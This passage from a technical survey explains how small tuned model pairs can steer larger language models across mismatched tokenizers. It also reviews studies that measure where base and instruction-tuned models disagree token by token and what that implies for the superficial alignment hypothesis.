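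The paper also argues that earlier methods have a ceiling, because a large model guided by a small one ends up imitating it. The proof concerns guidance whose strength grows without limit, which reduces the output to the small model's most likely token at every step. The formula in the proof has the same form as LLMdoctor's, so the ceiling applies to LLMdoctor too. At moderate strength, a combination can be better than either model. The paper's tests agree with this, since performance rose until the exponent reached 0.8 and then declined. If the small tuned model's probability is divided by the untuned model's, the output in the limit is instead the token with the highest ratio, which could be better than the small model's most likely token or complete junk.

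Other work has tried to reduce the amount of search and steering. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) varies the number of drafts between blocks of text, where earlier methods kept it constant. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) corrects only some tokens, using a model that estimates the value of each candidate. When that model was much smaller than the one it steered, correcting an even smaller share of tokens than usual often gave the best results. A weak guide may be most useful when it intervenes only where it can improve the output.

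*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) combines a small safety-tuned model, the guide, with beam search to make larger models refuse harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the search and the guide's safety training each contributed about half of the improvement. In one test, a 7B base model refused 80.2% of harmful requests with a 0.5B guide and 98.2% with a 7B guide. The paper attributes most of this gap to the guides' calibration rather than their size.

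## Models with different tokenizers

The steering rule adds the three models' logits entry by entry, so each entry must stand for the same token in all three. A small tuned model and its untuned version nearly always share a vocabulary, because tuning seldom changes it. A large model from the same family usually shares it too. But if the best small pair comes from one developer and the large model from another, S⁺ − S⁻ may contain corrections for tokens the large model lacks.

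### Why the scores do not line up

When two vocabularies number the same token differently, a lookup table can match token 500 in one with the identical token 7,312 in the other. The harder problem is that the vocabularies contain different tokens. For example, one tokenizer might split "Llama" into "Lla" and "ma" and another into "Ll" and "ama" (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Dynamic Collaboration of Multi-Language Models based on Minimal Complete Semantic Units*). The second model may then have no entry for "Lla".

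The overlap varies a great deal between families. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models*, counted the tokens that several pairs of models share:

| Models | Vocabulary sizes | Shared tokens | Share of the smaller vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 | 151,665 and 100,278 | 99,162 | 99% |
| Phi-2 and Llama 3.1 | 50,295 and 128,256 | 43,247 | 86% |
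| Phi-2 and Yi 1.5 | 50,295 and 63,992 | 32,932 | 65% |
| OLMo 2 and Falcon 3 | 100,278 and 131,072 | 62,538 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 and Falcon 3 | 151,665 and 131,072 | 63,552 | 48% |

*Cool-Fusion* (Liu, Quan and colleagues, 2024) reports much lower figures. Llama 3 and Phi-3 share only 6.4% of their combined vocabulary, and Phi-3 and GLM-4 share 7.5%. These percentages understate the overlap, because Phi-3 has only 32,038 tokens and Llama 3 has 128,256. Even if Llama 3 had every one of Phi-3's tokens, they would share only about 25% of the combined vocabulary.

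A shared token can also mean different things in two models. Suppose both vocabularies contain " wor" (with its leading space), but only the large model's contains " world". The small model begins "world" with " wor", so it gives " wor" a high probability whenever "world" is likely. The large model writes "world" as one token and uses " wor" only in a few rare words. Adding the two scores for " wor" would combine predictions about different words.

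### Matching each token to its nearest spelling

The method that takes the least compute pairs each token in the large model's vocabulary with the most similar token in the small models' vocabulary. Similarity is usually measured by edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. Each of the large model's tokens then receives the correction that the two small models give to its match. The matching is done once, in advance, so it adds no time to generation.

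Zhang and colleagues used this method with their 1.5B Qwen guide to steer instruction-tuned models from other families: Llama 3.3 70B, OLMo 2 32B and LG's EXAONE 3.5 32B. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose for all three, and EXAONE gained the most, 25.9 points.

The method loses accuracy whenever the nearest spelling has a different meaning, as with "cat" and "car". If the small vocabulary contains only single digits, the nearest matches for "128" are "1", "2" and "8", and their corrections give no information about 128. Cong Liu and colleagues object to matching by such rules for this reason. They also doubt that methods relying on many shared tokens would work for Chinese, where some tokenizers split characters into bytes and others encode their shape or pronunciation.

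Zhang and colleagues probably saw large gains partly because their guide mostly raises the logits of ordinary words such as "Wait" and "alternatively". According to Hao and colleagues, about 90% of common English words are single tokens, so most of these words would have had exact matches. OLMo 2 was also an easy case if the guide's vocabulary contains almost all of its tokens, as Qwen2.5's does. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the matching with an exact method, so their results do not show how much the matching reduced accuracy.

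### Pooling the models' candidates

Another approach combines the models' probabilities over every token in any of their vocabularies. Each model assigns zero probability to the tokens it lacks. To save computation, some versions include only the few most likely tokens from each model.

Pooling the vocabularies works fairly well for averaging models' probabilities and badly for multiplying them. Chijiwa and colleagues combined Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-7B, which alone solved 71.3% and 76.7% of GSM's arithmetic problems. The average of their probabilities solved 80.7% and the product only 27.6%. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the product scored 1.9%, although each model alone scored at least 37%. The product gives zero probability to any token that one model lacks, so if the other model puts most of its probability on that token, the product chooses among unlikely ones.

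Steering also multiplies each token's weight in the large model by a ratio, S⁺/S⁻. For a token that the small pair lacks, this ratio is zero divided by zero, and the natural choice is to leave the token uncorrected. In the example about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, the small pair cut the weight of "1955" to a tenth. If the large model's tokenizer split the year into "195" and "5", and the small vocabulary had no "195", the cut would not take effect.

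Keeping only each model's top candidates is even riskier. Hao and colleagues replace missing probabilities with one in a billion, which is harmless when probabilities are averaged. But steering divides S⁺'s probability by S⁻'s. If S⁺ gives one of its top candidates 10% and that token falls just outside S⁻'s top candidates, the ratio becomes 100 million. The two small models share a vocabulary, so a developer can avoid this by calculating the ratio from their complete lists of probabilities and pooling only afterwards.

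Hao and colleagues' other idea is more useful for steering. They compare whole words, numbers and punctuation marks instead of tokens. If a model's next token is only part of a word, the model continues until the word is complete, and the word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. "Llama" has one probability in each model, however the tokenizer splits it. They average these probabilities over the models that roughly agree at that point. On four sets of mathematics problems, three models combined this way averaged 83.4%, compared with 82.1% for the best single model.

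For steering, the large model could propose its most likely next words and the small pair could reweight them. The word-level ratio is well defined, but the pair could not promote a word outside the large model's short list. Steering has the same limit when an API lists only 20 candidates.

### Requiring the models to agree on the text

Wicks, Ravisankar and colleagues (2025), in *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies*, let each model keep its own tokens and require only that the resulting texts be compatible. Two texts are compatible if one is the beginning of the other. The program keeps the longest text so far as the shared text. A model that has reached its end waits while the others catch up:

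| Step | First model adds | Second model adds | Shared text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Lla" | "Ll" | "Lla" |
| 2 | (waits) | "ama" | "Llama" |
| 3 | "ma" | (waits) | "Llama" |

At each step, the program must find the best-scoring compatible combination of tokens. Two vocabularies of 100,000 tokens give ten billion combinations, too many to check. The program instead sorts each model's tokens by score and starts with the top token from each. If they are incompatible, it adds two new combinations to a queue, each replacing one token with the next on its list. It then tests the best-scoring combination in the queue and repeats until it finds a compatible one.

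This is fast if the models tend to generate similar text. Wicks and colleagues tested it on translation, where they expected the models to agree early and often because a sentence has relatively few acceptable translations. The combination frequently translated better than either model alone.

They gave all the models equal, positive weights, and the search would work much less well for steering. It would have to sort the small pair's list by the difference between S⁺ and S⁻, and the tokens with the largest differences are often junk, as work on contrastive decoding found. The search would start with those tokens and might go through thousands of combinations before reaching a sensible one.

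### Reducing every model to the shared tokens

The tokens the models share are a natural common vocabulary, but removing all the others greatly reduces performance. When Chijiwa and colleagues restricted Qwen2.5-3B to its tokens of at most four bytes, its GSM score fell from 71.3% to 23.7%. The model had learned to write long words as single tokens, so it gave little probability to the short tokens that spell them.

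Their lossless method transfers the probability instead of deleting it. The reduced model predicts the next shared token in the text the original model would write if each of its tokens were then split into shared ones. To find a shared token's probability, the method adds up the probabilities of all the original tokens whose split begins with it.

The paper's example uses text made only of the symbols 0 and 1. The original tokens are 0, 1, 00 and 001, with first-token probabilities of 10%, 10%, 50% and 30%. The shared vocabulary lacks 001, so that token splits into 00 and 1. The probability that the first token is 00 therefore becomes 50% + 30% = 80%.

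To compute the next token, the program has to account for both possible sources of 00. If the original token was 001, which has a probability of 30%, the next shared token must be 1. If it was 00, which has a probability of 50%, the original model continues with 0 at 60%, 00 at 30% and 001 at 10%. The shared token 0 then gets 50% × 60% = 30%, and 00 gets 50% × 40% = 20%. Dividing by 80%, the total probability of the first shared 00, gives 37.5% for 0, 37.5% for 1 and 25% for 00. The chance that the text begins with 000 is 50% in both the original and the reduced model.

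Chijiwa and colleagues prove that reducing a model's vocabulary gives every text the same probability as under the original model, provided the original model never splits text in a way its tokenizer would not. When they reduced Qwen2.5-3B's vocabulary to single bytes, its GSM score was almost unchanged at 71.2%. The product of Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-7B scored 81.1% over their shared tokens, compared with 27.6% over their pooled vocabulary.

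The practical version is an approximation, because it adds up only the 300 most likely original tokens. Cutting the list too short changes the distribution considerably. Falcon3-7B solved 47.5% of the GSM problems with sampling. Keeping only the top token raised this to about 79%, because sampling became nearly the same as greedy decoding. Keeping 250 tokens brought it back to about 50%.

Chijiwa and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of models but did not divide by any model's probabilities, as steering does with S⁻. If S⁻ reaches a shared token only through tokens outside its top 300, that shared token would get a probability of zero, and the ratio would be infinite. Summing over all of S⁻'s tokens would avoid this without any more passes through the model.

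### Converting each model to predictions over bytes

Computers store all text as bytes, and there are only 256 possible bytes. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. If every model predicts the next byte, their lists of possible outputs always match. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* shows how to make an ordinary model predict bytes without retraining it.

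Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). The tokenizer starts with single bytes and merges neighbouring pieces in a fixed order until no more merges apply. Each text therefore has one standard split, and training uses only those splits.

This causes trouble when a text stops in the middle of a word. If someone gives the 1B version of OLMo 2 the text "Hello wor", the tokenizer splits it into "Hello" and " wor". The obvious next token is "ld", but the model gives it a probability of only about 0.05%. In training, "Hello world" was always split into "Hello" and " world", so "ld" never followed " wor". Given only "Hello", the model gives " world" a probability of 3%, which is about 60 times as high.

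A model that writes one byte at a time is in the middle of a word at most steps, so it needs a solution to this problem. The method considers every way in which the final text might be split, given that the end is not yet known. It keeps a tree of token sequences that meet three conditions:

1. The sequence's text begins with the text so far.
2. Only the last token may run past the end of the text so far.
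3. The tokenizer would itself produce the sequence.

For "Hello wor", the tree includes "Hello" followed by " world", " work" or any other token that starts with " wor". It excludes the sequence "Hello", " wor", "ld" because the tokenizer would merge " wor" and "ld".

The third condition keeps the tree small. Without it, a string of 100 characters has so many splits that scoring them all would mean processing about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens. With it, the method averaged 24.2 tokens, compared with 23.5 for ordinary tokenisation. The tree branches only near the end because everything except the last few bytes has only one valid split. The program can check the condition quickly because a BPE sequence is valid exactly when every neighbouring pair of tokens is valid.

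To predict the next byte, the program multiplies the token probabilities along each branch to get the probability of that sequence. It then groups the sequences by the byte that follows the text so far, adds up the probabilities in each group and divides each sum by the total. Suppose the text so far is "Hello wor". After "Hello", the token " world" has a probability of 3%, and all the other tokens that start with " wor" add up to 0.5%. The next byte is then "l" with a probability of at least 3/3.5, or 86%.

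After the program chooses a byte, it removes the branches that do not match that byte. If a remaining branch ends where the text now ends, the program runs the model again to find the tokens that can follow.

Some tokenizers have rules that depend on text the model has not generated yet. OLMo 2, for instance, normally merges two spaces into one token but keeps them separate if a digit follows. The program then keeps branches for both possibilities until later bytes determine which is correct.

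The conversion ignores the small probability that the model gives to non-standard splits. The researchers tested it by having the 1B OLMo 2 model predict the next character at random points in 100,000 English documents, and measured the error in bits per character, where lower is better. The model's ordinary token predictions scored 0.85, the byte method scored 0.87, and simply tokenising the unfinished text scored 6.94.

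### One steered byte

The question about Yo-Yo Ma shows how steering works with bytes. Suppose the answer so far is "He was born in" followed by a space. The space is the start of an unfinished token, so each model's tree contains the tokens that begin with a space. The numbers below are invented.

The large model gives " Paris" a probability of 30%, " Prague" 2%, " Boston" 8% and " the" 24%. Its other tokens do not start with a space, so they do not fit the text. The small models have no token for " Paris", so they write " Par" and then "is". Tuning the small model raises the probability of " Par" from 12% to 24%, " P" from 4% to 8% and " Bos" from 16% to 32%, and lowers that of " the" from 32% to 16%.

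For the large model, the next byte is "P" with a probability of (30 + 2)/64, or 50%. Doing the same for the other bytes and models, and then applying the steering rule with α = 1, gives:

| Next byte | Large base (L) | Small untuned (S⁻) | Small tuned (S⁺) | Ratio S⁺/S⁻ | L × ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 25% | 40% | 1.6 | 0.800 | 70% |
| B | 12.5% | 25% | 40% | 1.6 | 0.200 | 17% |
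| t | 37.5% | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.150 | 13% |

The program doesn't need to match " Paris" with " Par", because both add to the probability of "P". If it draws "P", the large model's tree keeps only " Paris" and " Prague", and the model's next byte is "a" with 94% probability.

Each model's conversion to bytes is nearly exact, but the combination still normalises at every step, and each word now takes several steps. The ratio for "P" blends the small pair's corrections for all words that start with "P". The ratios for the later bytes restore the right total correction for each word, but dividing by the sum at each byte loses information, just as dividing at each token does. Carrying several weighted drafts, as in sequential Monte Carlo ensembling, could reduce this error. Comparing byte-level with token-level steering on models that share a vocabulary would show how large the error is, but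 the paper does not do this.

### Llama steered by a pair from OLMo

The byte method is what allowed the OLMo 2 1B pair to steer Llama 3.1 8B in the experiment described earlier. The full scores, in percent with 95% margins of error, are:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 1B, tuned | Llama steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 33.5 ± 0.9 | 33.5 ± 0.9 |
| GSM | 55.3 ± 2.6 | 51.9 ± 2.7 | 76.6 ± 2.2 |
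| MMLU | 27.8 ± 0.7 | 35.2 ± 0.8 | 59.5 ± 0.8 |

The paper says that the steered model consistently outperforms both Llama and the tuned OLMo model, but on AlpacaEval 2 it only equals the tuned OLMo model. The MMLU gain is large partly because Llama, which was given no worked examples, scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The GSM gain is the most convincing, because Llama's score before steering was reasonable.

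The main drawback of the byte method is its speed. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote 512 bytes, it produced 183 bytes per second with ordinary tokens and 37 with the byte method. The prompt averaged five bytes per token, so this nearly fivefold slowdown comes almost entirely from running the model once per byte. Two 1B models would add about 25% to the computation of each pass, so steering Llama this way takes roughly six times the computation of running it normally. Restricting the models to the tokens they share is faster. In Chijiwa and colleagues' test with Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-7B, it produced 33.5 bytes per second, while the byte method produced 17.0.

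The method's program works with the tokenizers of Llama 3, Qwen, DeepSeek, OLMo and OpenAI's gpt-oss, but not with those of Llama 2, Gemma or Kimi K2. Special tokens, such as the marker that ends a text, are not made of bytes and need to be matched separately. The program matches the markers for the start and end of a text automatically, but a developer has to match any others by hand. A mistake in matching these could be serious, because much of the effect of tuning is on when a model stops.

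### Scoring decoded text

A program can also combine models without combining their next-token scores. In *Cool-Fusion*, each model writes a short segment of text, ending at the first point where every tokenizer has a complete piece. Each model then scores all the segments by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability, and the program keeps the segment with the lowest average. In one example, Llama 3 continued "LLMs are" with "not", and Phi-3 continued it with "trained". The average perplexity was 15.9 for "not" and 152.2 for "trained", so the program kept "not".

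Fusing Llama 3, Phi-3 and GLM-4 piece by piece raised accuracy on GSM by 8.0% relative to Llama 3 alone, which solved 69.1% of the problems. Letting each model write a complete answer and keeping the one with the lowest average perplexity raised it by 12.5%, and combining the two methods raised it by 17.4%. The program ran about six times slower than a single model, mainly because the models exchange text and call their tokenizers so often.

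Perplexity is averaged per token, so it is awkward for comparing models with different tokenizers. The first token of a word is usually the hardest to predict, so a piece that contains more of a word tends to have a lower perplexity. Cong Liu and colleagues cut the pieces at common boundaries to reduce this bias. The log-ratio between the small models S⁺ and S⁻ largely avoids it because both split the text the same way. Chunk-level beam search therefore works across tokenizers without conversion.

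The best choice is usually a small pair from the large model's own family, which needs none of these methods. Without one, matching tokens by spelling is reasonable if the vocabularies are nearly the same and the correction mostly affects common words. It is a poor choice for numbers, code or languages whose words the tokenizers split differently. The byte method is the safest for research, where a distorted correction could be mistaken for a real effect of tuning. It is also the only exact conversion here with a published steering result. Reduction to shared tokens is more attractive for regular use because it is faster, but someone first has to test it with a model in the denominator.

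Pooling vocabularies and searching for agreement are suited to ensembles, in which every model has a positive weight. If a private model returns text but no scores, the only option is to score the decoded text.

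## Where base and tuned models disagree, and what that shows about alignment

At most positions, tuning barely changes a model's next-token predictions. Several groups have located the positions where a base model and its tuned version disagree, partly to find out what tuning does. Many conclude that it mainly changes how the model answers and leaves its knowledge unchanged, but this conclusion is less well supported than the measurements.

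### Ranking one model's words with another

Most later studies use a measurement from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023). A tuned model first answers a question by greedy decoding. The researchers then give the base model the same question and the tuned model's answer, one token at a time. At each position, they record the rank of the tuned model's next token in the base model's predictions.

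A position is unshifted if the tuned model's token is also the base model's first choice, marginal if it is the second or third choice, and shifted if it ranks lower. The same fact can fall into different categories depending on the words before it. In the example about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, the large base model gave 1955 a probability of 60% and Paris 30%. If the tuned version answered "Paris" straight away, that position would be marginal. If it began with "He was born in the city of", "He" might be shifted, but "Paris" would then probably be unshifted.

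Lin and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 questions with Llama 2 7B and its chat version. They found that 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name, weight and length all fell at unshifted positions. They also compared Llama 2 7B with Vicuna 7B, and Mistral 7B with its instruction-tuned version. They give a range of 5% to 7% shifted positions for the three pairs, although Vicuna and the tuned Mistral model had only supervised fine-tuning and Llama 2 Chat also had RLHF.

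Many of the shifted tokens open a reply politely ("Thank", "Hello", "glad", or "Of" in "Of course"). Others organise the reply ("Here" before a list, "1" before its first item, or "Rem", the start of "Remember", which often introduces a closing reminder). A third group appears in refusals and warnings ("However", "cannot", "sorry" and "apolog").

The shift between the base and tuned models was greatest at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice ranked, on average, above fifth among the base model's predictions, and near the end the base model could assign it a probability close to 1.

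On arithmetic problems, Fei and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B disagreed with its chat version at more than 90% of the positions where the base model gave its top token a probability below 10%. Nudging relies on this pattern. For Llama 2 and Gemma 2, the large tuned model's choice at shifted positions was among the small tuned model's top three 58% to 88% of the time, depending on the test. For OLMo, it was 38% to 47%, so a small pair is a much less reliable substitute in some model families than in others.

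### What the correction changes in a steered model

"Tuning Language Models by Proxy" reports a similar analysis of a steered model. For each token that the steered Llama 2 13B chose, the paper subtracts the unsteered 13B model's probability for that token from the steered model's. A large difference means that the correction from the 7B chat pair was responsible for the choice.

For the arithmetic problems in GSM, they split each equation at the equals sign. In the problem about the ducks, a solution might contain "16 − 3 − 4 = 9". Writing the left side requires working out how to solve the problem, after which the right side has only one correct value. The average difference was 0.131 for tokens on the left and 0.056 for tokens on the right, a statistically significant gap. They concluded that the correction contributes more to formulating reasoning steps than to stating facts.

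This is reasonable evidence about reasoning steps but weaker evidence about facts. Once the left side of an equation is written, the model only has to do the subtraction, which a 13B base model often gets right without help, so there was less to correct. The right side also tests calculation rather than recall of facts, such as where someone was born.

For TruthfulQA's misleading questions, the researchers listed the ten words whose probability rose most, among words that occurred at least 100 times, and the phrases in which those words most often appeared. Some of these phrases are matters of manner, such as "Here are some of" and "It's important to". Others are "I cannot provide", "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". The researchers class all of these as stylistic changes, but calling a belief a common myth also means saying it is false, which can be the whole answer to a TruthfulQA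 question.

### Reinforcement learning shifts fewer tokens than imitation

Ouyang and colleagues use a simpler measure, the path coverage rate, which corresponds to the unshifted share. For Qwen2.5 models trained by reinforcement learning, the rate was similar across sizes, at 96.0% for 7 billion weights, 95.6% for 14 billion and 95.2% for 32 billion.

These rates are much higher than the 77.7% for Llama 2 Chat, but the models, the questions and the training all differ. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison by training models in two ways on reasoning problems they built from computer programs. They used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards each attempt at a problem relative to the model's other attempts at it. They applied the measurement from Lin and colleagues to both.

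| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat: supervised, then RLHF | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| *The Imitation Game*: supervised | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| *The Imitation Game*: GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

After supervised training, the shifted words included "requested", "allowed", "algorithm" and "grid", which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the model had picked up the phrasing of the training solutions. After GRPO, the few shifted words included "count", "sum", "operation" and "determined". These word clouds are weak evidence at best, since "algorithm" relates to reasoning as much as "operation" does.

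Supervised training shifted more tokens than reinforcement learning because it imitates text from another source, including its turns of phrase. Reinforcement learning rewards only the model's own solutions, so a token that the model almost never picks is seldom rewarded. The GRPO run also used a small learning rate, a penalty for divergence and only 190 steps, and a longer or less restrained run would probably have shifted more tokens.

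### Swapping the disagreeing tokens

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team tested whether the differences between a base model and its tuned versions matter, which counting them does not show. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. SimpleRL used GRPO with fairly strict limits on how far the model could move, and DAPO used looser limits and no KL penalty. The team measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two models' KL divergences from the midpoint between their distributions. It is zero when the models agree and cannot exceed 0.69. On solutions to AIME 2024 problems, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model produced far more positions with a high divergence.

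The team then let one model write a solution and had the other supply the token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. In the table, "inserted" means tuned tokens placed in the base model's solutions, and "reverted" means base tokens placed in the tuned model's solutions. The counts are averages per solution and leave out swaps that did not change the token.

| Contest and training | Inserted | Base accuracy, before and after | Reverted | Tuned accuracy, before and after |
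|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% → over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% → under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5.0% → over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32.0% → under 4.5% |

All of SimpleRL's gains depended on a few dozen tokens, and DAPO's larger gains depended on a few hundred. Accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were replaced with the base model's choices, so no single token was decisive across the whole set of problems. Most of the replacements were reasonable words that a person might consider equivalent, but the solutions still went wrong.

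These experiments closely resemble steering, but here the tuned 32B model itself determined where to intervene and what to write. In steering, that guidance comes only from a small tuned model and its untuned version. The results therefore show how little a perfect correction would need to change, but not whether a small pair can find those changes.

### Shifts over the length of an answer

For chat models, the shift shrinks as the answer gets longer. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that this does not hold for models that write long reasoning. They gave solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to three models with 1.5 billion weights and recorded how often each model's top-ranked token differed from the one in the solution.

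With the small base model and the small instruction-tuned model, the mismatch rate fell steeply to about 20%, then rose and stayed at around 30%. With a small reasoning model, it was low throughout. The first two comparisons mix the effect of reasoning training with a twentyfold difference in size. If size were the main cause, the small reasoning model should also have disagreed often.

Most of the mismatches came at the start of a sentence, with words like "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively". The mismatch rate dropped from about 40% to 15% within the first several tokens of a sentence and kept falling until the next sentence began. A base model can apparently finish most of the sentences but would not have started them the same way.

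The reasoning model in this study learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which probably explains why it disagreed with the others much more often than Ouyang and colleagues' models did. *Sparse but Critical* supports this explanation. After supervised fine-tuning, the divergence stayed high throughout the response. After reinforcement learning, it was highest at the beginning, fell in the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops.

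### The argument that alignment is superficial

In this debate, "alignment" means training a model to follow instructions and match human preferences. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. The name comes from the 2023 paper *LIMA*, which tuned a 65-billion-weight model on only 1,000 examples and found that it did surprisingly well against ChatGPT. That was indirect support, and Lin and colleagues offered their token measurements as direct support. Their argument runs as follows:

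1. Given the same preceding text, the base model and the tuned model make the same choice at most positions.
2. Where they differ, the words mostly concern style, structure or refusal, and seldom facts.
3. If the base model ranks a fact first, it learned that fact in pretraining.
4. So tuning supplies the manner of answering, and pretraining supplies the content.

Agreement between base and tuned models at most positions is well established for chat tuning and reinforcement learning, but it is less complete after supervised training on long reasoning.

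The claim about which words differ has weaker support because it rests largely on lists of frequent words. Such lists favour style, since "However" can occur in hundreds of answers while a particular name or date usually occurs in one. Proxy tuning's list excluded words with fewer than 100 occurrences, which would leave out almost every fact. The word alone is also a poor guide to whether the models disagree. In *Sparse but Critical*, "the" was among the most common words at high-divergence positions, although the two models agreed at most of its occurrences. Marking individual answers token by token, as in the Chihuahua example, is better evidence but hard to summarise over many answers.

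The rank a base model gives the correct token is a good way to infer whether it knows a simple fact. The text before a dog's weight doesn't reveal the number, so a base model that ranks the right number first must have learned it. The inference fails for reasoning, because the preceding text may already contain the hard part. A base model that ranks 9 first after "16 − 3 − 4 =" can subtract, but it might never have set up that calculation itself.

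Prompting is a separate test. If a base model already has the content, a prompt that shows it the right manner should be enough to make it answer like a tuned model. Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, uses a 1,011-token prompt with general instructions and three example answers in the style of a polite assistant. OpenAI models scored answers to 1,000 requests on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety, each from 1 to 5.

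| Base model | Tuned version | Base model with URIAL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.47 | 4.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.44 | 4.63 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.67 | 4.74 |

With a plain template and no examples, Llama 2 7B scored only 2.90. In one case, prompting the base model recovered knowledge that tuning seemed to have damaged. The tuned Mistral 7B denied that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the prompted base model correctly answered that it was now called Meta.

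These scores are impressive, but several of the six qualities depend on presentation, which the prompt demonstrates. The open models were all weaker than OpenAI's on code and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues say those tasks may still need tuning.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate the shallow part of alignment and add only that to a base model. This was enough to make the model's output safe and non-toxic. The model still did worse than the fully tuned one on GSM and TruthfulQA, and the method could not reduce the divergence between them to zero. Style therefore accounts for much of what alignment does in conversation, but for less when a question has a right answer.

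### Disagreement about what counts as knowledge

Lambert rejects the hypothesis and calls his alternative the elicitation theory. He accepts that pretraining sets a model's potential, but argues that drawing it out takes far more than teaching the model a style. As evidence, he cites a model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed almost nothing except its post-training. He also notes that *LIMA* was about alignment and style, which academic researchers mostly worked on at the time.

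This dispute is partly about words. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), critics have taken the hypothesis to mean that a model with the relevant knowledge should reach its best performance after very little tuning, and have shown that many tasks need a lot. The paper defines the hypothesis more precisely, using the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. The tuned versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B needed much shorter programs than the pretrained versions to reach the same strong scores. On this account, tuning makes abilities easier to reach, and how much tuning this takes is a separate question.

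Some tuning may also add abilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each elicit existing abilities or create new ones. Good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, and reinforcement learning under a strict penalty may only amplify what was already there. A result about one kind of tuning therefore doesn't show what alignment does in general.

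### Can a few tokens carry a deep change?

Even if these counts are right, one rare token can decide a whole answer. Changing "can" to "cannot" changes only one token but can reverse the answer, and in the swapping experiments about 29 tokens per solution made the difference between 25% and 8% accuracy.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the base model already ranked those tokens highly. At the high-divergence positions in *Sparse but Critical*, the tuned model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning selects among paths already available to the base model.

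However, a model can be reasonably likely to take each step of a solution and still almost never write the whole solution, because the chance of completing the sequence shrinks with every added step, as in the earlier ten-step example. The base model does solve some of these problems, so most of the choices cannot be necessary, but a token's rank at one position is clearly poor evidence that the model could have written the solution.

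How much tuning reorders the base model's candidates also depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) compared GRPO with another reinforcement learning objective designed to encourage exploration. At positions where the tuned and base models diverged, GRPO kept about 80% of the base model's leading candidates. The other objective kept only about 50% of the top 20, and it was over ten times as likely to rank first a token that the base model had given a probability below one in 1,000. Sparse reordering is a property of common training methods and may not hold for future ones.

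### Measuring on text the base model would not have written

Another objection is that the standard measurement overstates how closely the base model agrees with the tuned model, because the base model sees the tuned model's answer so far as its prompt. By the tenth token, it has a polite, relevant beginning and only has to continue it. On its own, it would soon have diverged. If it agreed with the tuned model at 95.2% of positions and the mismatches fell at random, it would match an entire stretch of 100 tokens less than 1% of the time.

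The objection applies to counting ranks more than to the choice of text. By a standard identity, the KL divergence between two models over whole responses is the sum of their divergences at each token, averaged over the tuned model's own answers:

$$D_{KL}(\pi_{tuned} \,\|\, \pi_{base}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{tuned}} \sum_t D_{KL}\big(\pi_{tuned}(\cdot|x,y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{base}(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)$$

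The tuned model's text is therefore the right place to measure this divergence, provided that researchers add up the values over the whole answer. Two models can look almost identical token by token and still write very different answers. An average of only 0.05 nats per token comes to 30 nats over 600 tokens, which makes a typical answer from the tuned model about ten trillion times as likely under that model as under the base model.

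Measuring disagreement on text the base model wrote tests the objection directly. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had the 0.6-billion-weight base version of Qwen3 write solutions and compared its predictions at each position with those of an 8-billion-weight reasoning model. About 8% of tokens accounted for most of the noticeable disagreement, and the largest disagreements most often came about 5% of the way through. Words that plan the solution made up 1.9% of all tokens but 14% of the 1% of tokens where the models disagreed most.

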